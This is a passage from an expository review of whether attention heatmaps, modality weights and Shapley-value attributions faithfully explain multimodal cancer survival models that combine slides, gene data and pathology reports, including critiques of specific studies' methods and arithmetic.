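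Step size is another limitation. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that the decisive evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of a very large image, so the first step of an evenly spaced curve may remove all of it. The paper uses steps that start very small and grow. With groups of 1%, the benchmark can't distinguish a heatmap that ranks the decisive patch first from one that ranks it fiftieth out of 10,000.

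Removing patches can also understate the importance of tissue that has a substitute elsewhere on the slide. In a breast tumour dataset, Li and Su searched for small sets of patches such that each set alone was enough to preserve the predicted class and nearly all of its probability. With sets of eight patches, about 73% of slides had at least two such sets that didn't overlap. Removing one set may change the prediction little because the other is still there. A heatmap with one score per patch can't show that either set would have been enough.

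### A check against measured gene activity

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tested heatmaps without removing patches. They used four breast cancer slides on which other researchers had measured gene activity at each location (spatial transcriptomics). They cut the slides into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches and trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in each region from the image, without giving it the measurements for individual patches. If the model had learned to recognise the tissue in which the gene is active, a good heatmap should resemble the measured map.

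For the gene FASN, the heatmaps from LRP, integrated gradients and Single correlated with the measurements at 0.54–0.78 on three of the four slides. On the fourth, LRP failed and the other two did moderately well. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37–0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on the third and about 0.15 on the fourth. Attention had lower correlations for both genes, and its FASN heatmap missed the regions of high activity.

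The experiment is small, and the researchers chose genes that the model could predict well. It also doesn't quite test faithfulness, because a model could predict FASN from tissue that tends to lie near the active cells, and a faithful heatmap would then disagree with the measurements. But the three methods that did best in the removal test also did best here, where the evidence doesn't depend on removing patches, so it is less likely that the removal test's design produced the ranking. No comparable measurement exists for survival.

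### Hot spots and concentrated attention

Zhang, Meng and colleagues had already reported in *DTFD-MIL* (2022) that attention heatmaps showed strong false hot spots on lymph node slides that contained no tumour, some of them in blank areas. They judged this by eye on a handful of examples, but the way people draw heatmaps makes such spots almost inevitable. *DTFD-MIL* rescales each slide's weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives even a healthy slide a patch with the maximum colour. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) converts attention scores to percentiles before colouring, which has a similar effect. A red area on such a map means only that its patches have more attention than others on the same slide.

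Percentiles can also hide how unequal the weights are. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the ten patches with the most attention held over 85% of the total on all three datasets. Yet 129 of the 155 tumour slides in the lymph node dataset contain between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches, so the models gave little weight to most of the tumour. On a slide with 10,000 patches, a percentile map would colour the top 1,000 in similar shades of red, although 990 of them share less than 15% of the attention.

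### Do heatmaps stay the same during training?

In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention weights on individual slides during training. After each pass through the training data, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a slide's weights with those from the previous pass. With four attention-based methods and two public datasets, the weights kept oscillating. A heatmap may therefore depend on when the developers stopped training.

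They fixed this by training the attention module to stay close to a slowly changing copy of itself, which made the heatmaps more stable and improved accuracy. A stable heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, since a model can produce the same misleading weights every time.

A hospital would most want to compare models trained separately on the same patients, like the eight text models of Wiegreffe and Pinter. Such comparisons are hard to find in published work on slide heatmaps. But any team that uses cross-validation already has several trained models. If it keeps a common set of test patients, it could show the same patient's heatmap from more than one model.

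### A significance test for bright patches

*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute a p-value for a high-attention patch. The method selects a patch whose attention score exceeds a threshold. It then finds the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue, takes the most central of these as a reference, and measures the distance between the two images. The null hypothesis is that the two patches differ only by random noise.

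An ordinary p-value would be wrong here, because the method chose both patches by looking at the data. Noise can push a patch over the attention threshold, and the same noise then makes it look different from normal tissue. Hashimoto and colleagues correct for this by comparing the observed distance $t$ only with outcomes that would have led to the same choices. Leaving out some technical conditions, the p-value is

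$$p = P(T \ge t \mid \text{same patch selected, same reference selected}).$$

On synthetic data, the correction kept the false alarm rate at the intended level. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise of known size. On real slides, the method was applied to tumour detection.

A small p-value means that the patch is unlikely to be normal tissue, but the test doesn't measure whether the patch affected the prediction. The blue ink from the earlier example would probably pass the test easily, whether or not the model used it. The comparison with normal tissue is also less helpful in survival prediction, because nearly every patch of a tumour is abnormal and the oncologist wants to know which abnormal tissue raised the risk.

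### What a pathologist's approval can show

As in the blue-ink example, a pathologist's approval shows only that a heatmap is plausible, because the pathologist compares the bright regions with medical knowledge, not with the model's output. Pathologists also expect to see tumour highlighted, which makes them more likely to approve a heatmap that does so.

A pathologist who approves of a heatmap may also credit the model with reasoning it cannot do. If the heatmap highlights the edge where a tumour invades healthy tissue, the pathologist may conclude that the model has recognised the pattern of invasion. But attention pooling doesn't receive the positions of the patches, so shuffling them across the slide would not change the risk score. Even models that receive positions may ignore them. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, shuffled the positions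 on breast cancer slides and found that the accuracy of several such models barely changed.

The HPV model in the benchmark study shows that a pathologist could approve a heatmap that is unfaithful to the model or reject one that is faithful. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide, counted the cells of each type in them and sorted the slides into groups. In one group, the important patches contained many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. The model may simply have learned to recognise the tonsil, where HPV-related tumours are common. Dense immune cells are a known sign of HPV in these cancers, so a pathologist who saw only the highlighted patches might well have approved.

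In another group, the important patches consisted mostly of tumour cells. On five of these slides, the pathologist found no typical signs of HPV, and the tissue looked more like an HPV-negative cancer. The model had classified many slides in the group correctly, possibly by using features that pathologists don't yet recognise. Rejecting such a heatmap because it looks wrong would mean discarding an accurate picture of what the model relied on.

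### From slide-only models to fused models

All 60 settings in the benchmark use slides alone. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues expect their methods to transfer directly to fused models but did not test any such models. There is little reason to think attention would do better there, because fusion adds steps between a patch's weight and the risk score. With a model like MCAT, which has one heatmap per gene family, the researcher must also decide which heatmap to test or how to combine them.

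The test would be simple to run on the kidney patient. It would involve removing patches from her slide, keeping her report and gene expression the same, and recording the risk score after each step. The scores could be hard to interpret, though. If her report already states that the tumour is high-grade, removing the high-grade tissue from the slide might hardly change the risk, and every heatmap would get an SRG near zero. Running LRP, Single and a random order on the same slide would help to distinguish a poor attention heatmap from a slide that had little influence on her prediction.

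## Do weights over whole modalities match each modality's measured contribution?

Hardly anyone has checked whether modality weights match measured contributions. A direct test compares each modality's weight with a separate measurement of how much that modality changes the same trained model's predictions. Researchers have made such comparisons for the depression and cognitive-decline models discussed earlier, where the weights were nearly equal although the effects differed. In cancer, Jiang and colleagues compared the average gating weights of their lymphoma model with the effect of removing modalities, and researchers in a lung cancer study changed the weights and measured the loss of accuracy. There still appears to be no patient-by-patient comparison for a cancer survival model.

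Cancer researchers have measured the contributions of modalities in other ways, though, often with the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value for two modalities

Removing a modality from the full model shows only what it adds when all the others are present. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes a Shapley-based measure for modalities, raises this limitation against an earlier score based on permuting one modality's data. The limitation matters when modalities overlap. Suppose the kidney patient's slide and report both show a high tumour grade, and her risk score rises by 0.5 whether the model has one of them or both. Removing either one alone leaves her score unchanged because the other is still there. Each therefore has a measured contribution of zero, although together they account for the whole increase.

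The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also counts what a modality adds when the other is absent. For a slide $W$ and gene expression $R$ (RNA), the model runs four times: with neither, with each alone and with both. If $v$ is the resulting risk score, the slide's Shapley value is

$$\phi_W = \tfrac12\,[v(W)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(W,R)-v(R)],$$

and the formula for RNA swaps the two letters. The two values always add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no data. In the example with the overlapping slide and report, each gets 0.25.

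The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = v(W,R)-v(W)-v(R)+v(\varnothing).$$

It is zero if the modalities' effects simply add up, positive if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if their effects overlap. It is −0.5 for the slide and report above.

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) illustrates the calculation with an invented patient. The model's output, a risk on a logarithmic scale, is 0 with no data, 0.4 with the slide, 0.6 with RNA and 1.05 with both. The slide adds 0.4 on its own and 0.45 when RNA is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. RNA adds 0.6 on its own and 0.65 when the slide is already present, so its value is 0.625. The two values add up to 1.05. The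 interaction is 0.05, the difference between the output with both and the sum of the outputs with each alone.

Swift and colleagues halve the interaction to 0.025 and report it as a share of its sum with the two Shapley values, about 2.4% here. Each Shapley value already includes half the interaction, so adding it as a third part counts some of it twice. They print 0.6 for RNA where their formula gives 0.625, and this error hides the double counting. Counting each part once would give 0.4 for the slide, 0.6 for RNA and 0.05 for the interaction, whose share would then be 4.8%.

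Their software may not follow the printed formulas exactly. They report an interaction share of 99.7% on artificial data built so that neither modality is informative alone, but the printed formulas would give about 33% if neither modality changed the score by itself. Their percentages for real patients could therefore be off by a factor of about two, though the interaction would still be small.

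### What takes the place of a missing modality

To test what a multimodal network predicts without the slide, a researcher still has to put something in the slide's place. Swift and colleagues normally used the dataset's average slide or RNA vector. For their cross-attention model, this gave an interaction share of 3.0%, compared with 3.5% when they inserted another patient's vector and 12.1% when they inserted zeros. No real slide has a vector of zeros, so the model was responding to an input unlike any in its training data. Swift and colleagues warn that high interaction figures in other papers may come from the same mistake.

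Shapley values for single modalities also depend on how missing modalities are handled. With three modalities, the Shapley value is the average of what a modality adds to the score across all six orders in which the three can enter the model. The kidney patient's values are −0.87 for the image, −1.38 for the report and +2.62 for the genes if a missing modality drops out, the others share its weight, and the score with no data is zero. They are +0.40, 0 and +0.09 if the average patient's data replace the missing modality and the weights stay fixed.

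Her attention weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A researcher who used the dropping-out version would find that the weights rank the three modalities in exactly the reverse order of their effect sizes, while one who used the average patient would find that the weights at least correctly identify the most important modality. Anyone testing modality weights therefore has to state the reference used, and preferably try more than one.

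*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) tries two references for measuring each modality's contribution. The model has six modalities, few enough to run every combination. One reference is the prediction for an input in which every modality has its average value, and the other is the average prediction over a sample of real participants. The two gave different results for the version of the model that fills gaps in a patient's record with averages. Arithmetic alone can produce such a difference, because if the model has already replaced a missing scan with the average scan, comparing that scan with the average must give it a value of zero.

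### Slides and RNA in 575 glioma patients

Swift and colleagues ran their main experiment on TCGA data from 575 people with glioma, 67 with glioblastoma and 508 with lower-grade tumours. An image network converted each patch into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and they took a plain average of these vectors to get one per patient. Another network condensed the activity of 12,778 genes into a vector of the same length.

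They then trained four fusion designs on these pairs of vectors: early fusion, cross-attention, bilinear fusion and gated fusion. Bilinear fusion multiplies transformed versions of the two vectors entry by entry, which should encourage interaction. Gated fusion computes a weight between 0 and 1 for RNA and gives the slide the rest.

| Fusion design | C-index | Slide share | RNA share | Interaction share |
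|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

In every design, slides supplied roughly 40% of the total, RNA roughly 55% and interaction about 4%. Even the bilinear model, which multiplies the modalities together, behaved almost as if it added two separate risk estimates. Swift and colleagues can't tell whether this is because tissue and genes carry independent information about glioma, or because the separate encoders had already removed any interaction. Combined features can still be useful when the interaction share is small. *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* (2026) applied SHAP to another survival model and found that features combining both modalities contributed more than features specific to one.

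Swift and colleagues' main finding, that the more accurate models had less interaction, is based on four models, and the early-fusion model was suspiciously weak. More careful tuning raised its C-index from 0.636 to 0.71. In a separate cross-validation, its interaction share was 1.05%, far below the 4.8% in the main results. The gated model's interaction was not significantly lower than early fusion's, and the three better models show no clear trend among themselves. The split between slides and RNA seems more reliable, since it hardly changed across four quite different designs.

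But the split is an average, so an oncologist could not assume that the slide contributes 40% for any particular patient. In one of the study's checks, slides contributed 38% and RNA 62%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, which probably reflects large differences between patients. Slides contributed more in glioblastoma (49.7%) than in lower-grade tumours (37.9%). The split also ignores direction, so a slide that lowers the predicted risk counts the same as one that raises it.

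The gated model was well suited to a direct test of modality weights. It computes weights for RNA and the slide that sum to 1, and Swift and colleagues computed Shapley values for the same model and patients. If the weights track contributions, patients with a higher RNA weight should have a larger RNA Shapley value. Swift and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### The correlation of 0.12

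Swift and colleagues report that the cross-attention model's attention weights correlated only weakly with patients' interaction scores (0.12), and they conclude that the two capture different aspects of the model's behaviour.

The weak correlation between modality weights and interaction scores does not show that the weights fail. A modality weight is supposed to reflect what the modality itself contributes, whereas the interaction score measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. If a model's weights matched the contributions perfectly and those contributions simply added up, every patient's interaction score would be zero, so the weights could not correlate with it. A weak correlation could therefore occur whether or not the weights were faithful.

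Swift and colleagues also don't define the attention weight they used, so another team could not repeat the measurement. Each modality enters the fusion step as one vector, so its softmax weight would be 1 for every patient, and a constant can't correlate with anything. They must therefore have used something else, perhaps the raw score before the softmax, or weights among several pieces if their code splits each vector.

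The interaction score was also associated with survival. Patients with above-median scores lived a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the others. They were older and more often had glioblastoma, but part of the association remained after adjustment. Swift and colleagues warn against treating the score as a new clinical marker, because it is calculated entirely from the model's risk predictions, and the model was trained to make those predictions correlate with survival.

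### How much slides contributed in 14 cancers

A much larger study also measured the slides' share of the prediction, using integrated gradients rather than the attention gates in its fusion layer. The study is *Pan-Cancer Integrative Histology-Genomic Analysis via Interpretable Multimodal Deep Learning* (2021), a preprint of the paper published in *Cancer Cell* as *Pan-cancer integrative histology-genomic analysis via multimodal deep learning* (2022). It trained models on slides and molecular data from 5,720 patients with 14 types of cancer, and used attention weights to show which patches of a slide stood out.

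In the preprint, slides accounted for 10.0% of the total attribution on average. Their share was nearly twice as high in papillary kidney cancer (16.5%) as in clear cell kidney cancer (8.9%). The researchers report no comparison between these shares and the gates, so it is unclear whether the gates would have weighted slides similarly.

The slide's share is 10% here and roughly 40% in the glioma study, so a share means little without its context. Both teams used TCGA slides and molecular data, but they studied different cancers, built different models and measured contribution in different ways. Any of these differences could explain the fourfold gap. The 8.9% is therefore a weak reason for the oncologist to distrust a chart that gives the kidney patient's image 66.5%, since another model, with other inputs, may well rely more on the slide.

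### Turning the weights up and down

The closest thing to a direct test in predicting cancer outcomes comes from a lung cancer model in *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response* (Vanguri, Luo and colleagues, 2022). The model predicted whether tumours in 247 patients with advanced disease would respond to immunotherapy, using the texture of lesions on CT scans, genetic alterations, and staining for PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to suppress the immune response.

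Their model gives each input its own risk score and its own attention weight, and the output is the weighted average of the risk scores. This is almost exactly the simple model behind the kidney patient's numbers. Vanguri and colleagues multiplied the weight $a_k$ of one input by a factor $m$ and rescaled all the weights so that they again summed to 1:

$$a_k' = \frac{m\,a_k}{1+(m-1)\,a_k}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1+(m-1)\,a_k}\quad (i\neq k).$$

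A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.91 with $m=10$ and 0.01 with $m=0.01$, which nearly removes the input. They tried factors from 0.01 to 100 and recalculated the model's accuracy for each.

Removing the CT texture of lung lesions or the genetic alterations reduced the fused model's AUC most, while removing PD-L1 inputs hardly changed it. Yet the pathologist's PD-L1 score was the best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the genetic data and 0.64 for the CT texture of lung lesions. Removing PD-L1 inputs may have had little effect partly because the model can draw on both the pathologist's score and the staining pattern, and one can stand in for the other.

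The effect on early progression was larger. With all inputs, patients in the highest-risk quarter were 3.8 times as likely to have progressed by four months as those in the lowest-risk quarter. The ratio fell to 3.2 without CT texture and to 2.3 without the genetic alterations.

So changing the weights changes this model's predictions. But Vanguri and colleagues don't compare the losses with the size of the weights, and an input with a small weight could still cause the biggest loss. The losses also describe accuracy across a group, not the effect on any one patient's score.

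For an individual patient, the model outputs each input's risk score along with its attention weight. A clinician can multiply the two to get that input's contribution, which is more useful than the weight alone.

### Equal weights, unequal contributions

Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues (2025) give a real example of the gap between weight and contribution in *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*. They predicted which patients with metastatic lung cancer would die within a year of starting immunotherapy. Their best model averages the predictions of three separate models, based on clinical data, PET/CT scan features and RNA, so each has a weight of one third for every patient with complete data.

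The Shapley values for 77 such patients differed in size and sign. In 20 of these patients, RNA's contribution opposed the final prediction. The combined model was right for 14 of them and wrong for the other six, where RNA favored the correct prediction. A chart of weights would show three equal bars for every patient, hiding disagreements between modalities that an oncologist would surely want to know about.

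Captier and colleagues also rebuilt Vanguri and colleagues' attention model and tested its accuracy on their own patients. They analyzed contributions mainly for the averaging model, so their results don't show whether the attention weights would have matched the Shapley values.

### Do differences between patients' weights mean anything?

One might expect weights to differ between patients in a model that learns them separately for each patient, yet papers often present this variation as a finding in itself. *Multi-modal Data Binding for Survival Analysis Modeling with Incomplete Data and Annotations* (2024) shows the modality attention scores of three patients as evidence of "strong clinical interpretability". *Missing-Modality-Aware Graph Neural Network for Cancer Classification* (2025) plots the weights of 20 patients and concludes that its model learns "patient-specific modality importance".

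Variation in the weights doesn't show that they match each modality's contribution. In the classification model's ovarian cancer data, DNA data had the highest weights, followed by microRNA. The paper links this to how rarely those two were missing. A model may therefore learn to give a modality little weight because hospitals often don't collect it, even if it is highly informative when available. Someone reading the chart of weights for one patient would then mistake a low weight that reflects data collection for information about the tumour.

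An easy way to test whether variation in the weights between patients affects performance is to give every patient the average weights and see whether the model gets worse. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 trained models in *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*. The models outline prostate cancer on MRI scans rather than predict survival, and a softmax gives each of three MRI sequences a weight. Half used nnU-Net, a convolutional network, and the other half used Mamba, which processes the scan as a sequence.

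The nnU-Net and Mamba models learned similar average weights. For nnU-Net, these were 0.52 for the T2 sequence and 0.26 and 0.22 for two diffusion sequences, which measure how water moves through tissue. nnU-Net's weights barely differed between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and replacing each patient's weights with the averages changed its detection score by only 0.001. Mamba's weights varied about 11 times as much, and the same replacement lowered its detection score by 0.036 on average. It also reduced the overlap between the predicted and true tumour outlines in all 15 models.

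The same weighting module therefore produced nearly constant weights in one network and useful ones in the other. A chart of nnU-Net's weights would show 52% for T2 in nearly every patient, so it couldn't explain why the model finds cancer in one patient and not in another. Shu and colleagues suspect that nnU-Net already weights the sequences inside its ordinary layers, which would make the gate redundant.

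Even for Mamba, the experiment shows only that the variation helps, not that a sequence's weight equals its contribution. The average weights give some reason to doubt that it does, because both networks gave T2 the largest weight, while Shu and colleagues describe the diffusion sequences as carrying most of the information about significant prostate cancer. But this only shows that the weights don't match medical knowledge, and the networks may really have relied on T2.

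### Which claims have survived testing?

A modality's weight does not always measure its contribution. It didn't in the depression model or in Captier and colleagues' averaging model. Attention also didn't dampen noise in the cognitive-decline model, which gave pure noise about an even share of the attention. Fan and colleagues claim that attention can dampen the noise in uninformative modalities.

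Whether learned weights improve predictions is a separate question. They did in Fan and colleagues' model and in Mamba, but adding the weighting module to nnU-Net lowered accuracy.

Nobody seems to have checked whether, in a particular survival model, patients with a larger weight on the image also have a larger measured contribution from it, which is the claim that matters most to the kidney patient's oncologist. *What are you looking at?* argues that modality scores based on attention must inherit the known failings of attention on single features, and recommends methods that treat the model as a black box. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is inferred from results on single features rather than whole modalities. A model with one attention layer over three vectors could have quite informative weights.

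The missing test would take little computation. With two modalities, Swift and colleagues needed four runs of the model per patient, and all 2,300 runs took about three minutes on an ordinary graphics card. A third modality would double the number of runs. A researcher would then compare each patient's weights with the signed and unsigned Shapley values, using at least two references for missing data, and repeat the comparison on retrained copies of the model.

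## What does a high weight on the pathology report mean?

A high weight on the pathology report may mean only that a fact was easier to extract from the text than from the slide image. The pathologist wrote the report after examining the tissue on the slide, so the report and the image often contain the same facts, such as the tumour's grade. When they do, the weights do not show which source matters medically.

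### The same grade in two inputs

Suppose a model predicts risk from tumour grade alone and gets the grade from both the slide ($g_S$) and the report ($g_R$). With weights that sum to 1, the risk score is

$$r = a_S\,g_S + a_R\,g_R.$$

If both grades are 3, the score is 3 whatever the weights are. A model with 90% of the weight on the report and one with 90% on the slide give the same score to every patient whose two grades agree, so they have the same C-index on those patients. The random starting point may determine which of the two models training produces.

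In practice, the grade is usually easier to read from one input than from the other. If the errors in the two readings are independent, their weighted average comes closest to the true grade when each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that reading's error. If the variance is four times as large for the slide as for the report, the best weights are 0.2 for the slide and 0.8 for the report. The report gets most of the weight because a typed digit is easier to read than tissue, even though the pathologist got that digit by looking at the tissue.

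The weights do matter when the copies disagree. If a typing error turns the report's grade from 3 into 1, the model with 90% on the report gives a score of 1.2 and the other gives 2.8. In a model this simple, a high weight on the report is a good reason to check the report for mistakes.

The information in real reports and slides overlaps only partly. Stage depends on how far the tumour has spread, including to lymph nodes, and a slide of the tumour often can't show that. Reports also omit things that a slide may show. *SCRIPT* (Loeffler, Reitsam and colleagues, 2026) searched 582 colorectal cancer reports from TCGA and found tumour and lymph node stage in 99.8% of them. Only 9.5% mentioned whether the tumour had invaded small vessels, and only one mentioned tumour budding, the small clusters of cells that break away at a tumour's edge.

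Some newer models combine the slide and the report early. *CRMSurv* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes their vectors by self-attention before adding the gene data. Any later attention on "pathology" in that model can't be cleanly attributed to the slide or the report.

### Reports and slides in 7,982 patients

The largest comparison of the two, *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025), covers 32 cancer types in TCGA. Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues turned each modality into a vector using foundation models, which are large networks that other researchers had already trained on broad collections of data. They fitted a Cox model to each modality and then another to the resulting risk scores.

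| Inputs | C-index |
|---|---|
| Cancer type only | 0.737 |
| Gene expression | 0.750 |
| Report | 0.752 |
| Slide | 0.754 |
| Slide and gene expression | 0.774 |
| Report and gene expression | 0.778 |
| Report and slide | 0.780 |
| Report, slide and cancer type | 0.779 |
| Report, slide and gene expression | 0.788 |

The report and slide predict survival about equally well, and together they do better than either alone, so neither merely repeats the other. Surprisingly, the report adds about as much to the slide (0.026) as to gene expression (0.028). If the report mainly restated what is on the slide, I would expect it to add less to the slide than to gene expression.

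A likely reason is that all three modalities contain the same important information, the type of cancer. Cancer type alone reaches 0.737, and adding it to the report and slide brings no improvement, presumably because both already contain it. Reports certainly do, since classifiers in *TCGA-Reports* (Kefeli and Tatonetti, 2024) recognised the 32 cancer types from report text with an average AUC of 0.992.

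A model trained on many cancers at once can rank many pairs of patients correctly from the diagnosis alone, because most thyroid cancer patients outlive most glioblastoma patients. A high weight on a kidney cancer patient's report might then reflect little more than the words "renal cell carcinoma". Every patient with that cancer has those words in the report, so they can't explain why one has a higher risk than another. The same problem affects the weight on clinical data in Fan and colleagues' pan-cancer model, because cancer type is one of its clinical variables.

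The better source varies by cancer type. The report did better than the slide in colon cancer (0.704 against 0.629) and slightly better in clear cell kidney cancer (0.698 against 0.685), while the slide did better in bladder cancer (0.604 against 0.576). These figures are rough, since the colon cancer test sets averaged only about 16 deaths each.

### How overlap distorts learned weights

Song and colleagues also report a hazard ratio for each input in their five-input model. Each ratio is the factor by which the predicted hazard changes when that input's risk score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The ratio was 2.19 for the report, 2.05 for the slide, 1.96 for gene expression, 1.32 for demographics and 0.64 for cancer type.

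The last figure is probably negative because the report, slide and gene scores all contain information about cancer type already, so adding them up counts it three times and the negative coefficient subtracts some of the excess. The model can still predict well, but the coefficient doesn't measure the medical importance of cancer type. Read that way, it would mean that a deadlier type of cancer lowers a patient's risk. Attention weights can't be negative, so in an attention model the same overlap might produce a small weight on cancer type and a large one on the report.

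Overfitting can distort the weights too. Song and colleagues normally shortened the slide vector to 256 numbers. When they used all 1,536, the slide model's C-index was 0.875 on its training patients but 0.700 on new ones. The fused model's C-index fell from 0.793 to 0.729, below the 0.752 for the report alone. The fusion step probably gave the slide too much weight because the slide model had performed so well in training.

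### Summarised reports and invented text

The wording of a report also affects how useful it is to a model. Song and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1, condense each report into one paragraph on diagnoses, test results, clinical history and microscopic findings. With the same text encoder, the C-index rose from 0.694 for the original reports to 0.752 for the summaries. In endometrial cancer it rose from 0.575 to 0.723. The summaries added no information about the patients, so the improvement must come from the form of the text. A model trained on summaries may therefore rely more on the report than one trained on the originals, although the medical facts are the same.

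Summaries can also contain errors. A medical student compared 40 of them with the original reports and corrected 24. Five of the corrections concerned lymph nodes, three concerned stage, and four removed information that was not in the report. In one case, the anonymised phrase "-year-old patient" had become a one-year-old patient, although the real patient was in their 40s.

Correcting the summaries did not change how well the predictions separated high-risk from low-risk patients. Song and colleagues suggest that the facts most important for survival were already correct. With only 40 patients, the test could easily have missed an effect, and we can learn little from it about how far any one patient's score moved. Explanations could still mislead, because a model trained on summaries may highlight a sentence that the pathologist never wrote.

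### What PS3's ablations show

Raza and colleagues measured what each modality adds to PS3 by testing the model with different inputs. The figures are averages over six cancers.

| Inputs | C-index |
|---|---|
| Genes, slide and report | 0.699 |
| Genes and report | 0.687 |
| Genes and slide | 0.653 |
| Slide and report | 0.644 |
| Genes | 0.652 |
| Report | 0.615 |
| Slide | 0.588 |

Leaving out the slide lowers the C-index by only 0.012, compared with 0.046 for the report and 0.055 for the genes. This is more likely because PS3 extracts little from the slide than because the report already describes it. The slide adds even less when the report is absent, raising the C-index from 0.652 with genes alone to 0.653. Another slide model, TransMIL, reached 0.623 on the same patients, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that condensing thousands of patches into 16 prototypes can lose fine detail.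 Differences of about 0.01 are also small compared with the full model's standard deviation across test runs, which ranged from 0.026 to 0.101 depending on the cancer.

Colorectal cancer raises the report's average, since text alone reached 0.805 there but averaged only about 0.58 in the other five cancers. Stage may explain much of this difference, because nearly all colorectal reports in TCGA contain it. Raza and colleagues' clinical comparison model used age, sex and, where available, grade, but not stage. Their results therefore can't show whether PS3 benefits from the pathologist's prose or would do as well with two staging codes.

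The *SCRIPT* study suggests that the codes account for much of the report's prognostic value. Loeffler and colleagues used a language model to sort 613 colorectal patients into high and low risk from their reports alone. The high-risk group had a death rate 2.77 times that of the low-risk group, but the label correlated with stage at 0.59. Adding the label to a model with age, sex, tumour and node stage, the number of affected nodes and a genetic marker raised the C-index by only 0.005 to 0.013, depending on the outcome. A two-value label discards a lot of detail, though, so a finer score from the same reports might add more.

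An ablation with retraining measures how well a model can rank patients across a population if it never has this modality. In the grade example, a model retrained without the report would take the grade from the slide, and its C-index would stay the same, even if the original model had put 90% of its weight on the report.

The result therefore can't show what the original model used for one patient. To find out, a researcher has to change that patient's report while keeping the trained model fixed. If the report's grade changed from 3 to 2, the score would fall by 0.9 in the model with 90% of its weight on the report and by 0.1 in the other model. The Shapley value, described earlier for whole modalities, also uses a fixed model.

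### Attention on segments and words

A weight on the report as a whole doesn't reveal which sentence led to it, so researchers also show attention within the text. PS3 ranks a report's segments by attention and drops the lowest-ranked ones only if the report is longer than average. It keeps every segment of other reports, including any note on how the laboratory handled the specimen. A segment's inclusion is therefore weak evidence of its importance.

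The model also ranks the segments before it uses the slide and gene data, so a segment can rank highly without being useful in combination with them. And because the model drops the segments below the cutoff, training provides no direct signal that a dropped segment would have helped. However, when Raza and colleagues raised the limit on retained text to the length of the 90th-percentile report, the C-index fell from 0.699 to 0.691, which they attribute to noise.

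One breast cancer study shows attention at the level of words. *Exploring personalized neoadjuvant therapy selection strategies in breast cancer* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used clinical variables, MRI scans (not tissue slides) and medical reports from 1,310 patients in the Netherlands to predict survival and the response to treatment given before surgery. In the radiology reports, attention highlighted a description of a mass extending towards the skin. In the pathology reports, it highlighted the percentage of tumour cells with oestrogen receptors, and in the medical records, the code "ct2n2", which gives the tumour and lymph node stage.

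These are sensible phrases to highlight, but receptor status and stage were also among the clinical variables. When Han and colleagues shuffled each clinical variable in turn, receptor status mattered most for predicting treatment response and node stage mattered most for predicting survival. The model could therefore have used the stage from the clinical variables while its attention highlighted the same stage in the text.

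Each modality supplies an estimate and a variance, and the model weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, much as in the grade example. This treats the modalities as independent evidence, so the overlap makes the combined estimate look more certain than it should. If the table and the report both contain "N2", for example, the model counts that fact twice.

Han and colleagues also froze the text encoder before they trained the model to predict outcomes. If their heatmaps show only the encoder's attention, they would highlight the same words whatever outcome the model predicted. The 241 American patients in the external test had no reports, so that test can't show whether the text helps at another hospital.

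### Scans, templates and hospital wording

Text can also contain shortcuts, features that predict survival in the training data without describing the disease. A heading that one hospital prints on all its reports could be a shortcut, like the blue ink in the earlier example.

Kefeli and Tatonetti took this risk seriously when they converted TCGA's scanned reports into the text that both PS3 and the embedding study use. They removed about 100,000 lines of identification codes, clinic-specific headings and other text irrelevant to the diagnosis. But they based their list of phrases to remove on 500 of roughly 24,000 pages and deliberately removed only what was clearly irrelevant, so some hospital-specific text probably remains.

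Kefeli and Tatonetti also removed check-box forms, because the scanning software recorded every option without showing which one the pathologist had ticked. A form with the options "well differentiated" and "poorly differentiated" would have put both phrases into the patient's text. Poor scans may remain as well. Kefeli and Tatonetti excluded 14 reports for scan quality across all cancers, whereas *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence* excluded 36 of 635 from colon cancer alone.

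Even without headings, wording can reveal the hospital. The clearest measurement comes from dental CT reports in *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026), where predicting a report's stock sentences from the scanning centre gave an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.663 for a model that used the scan itself. Wording also varies in cancer reports. *Development of message passing-based graph convolutional networks for classifying cancer pathology reports* lists several ways of writing grade 3, including "histologic grade: 3" and "histologic grade (mbr) 3".

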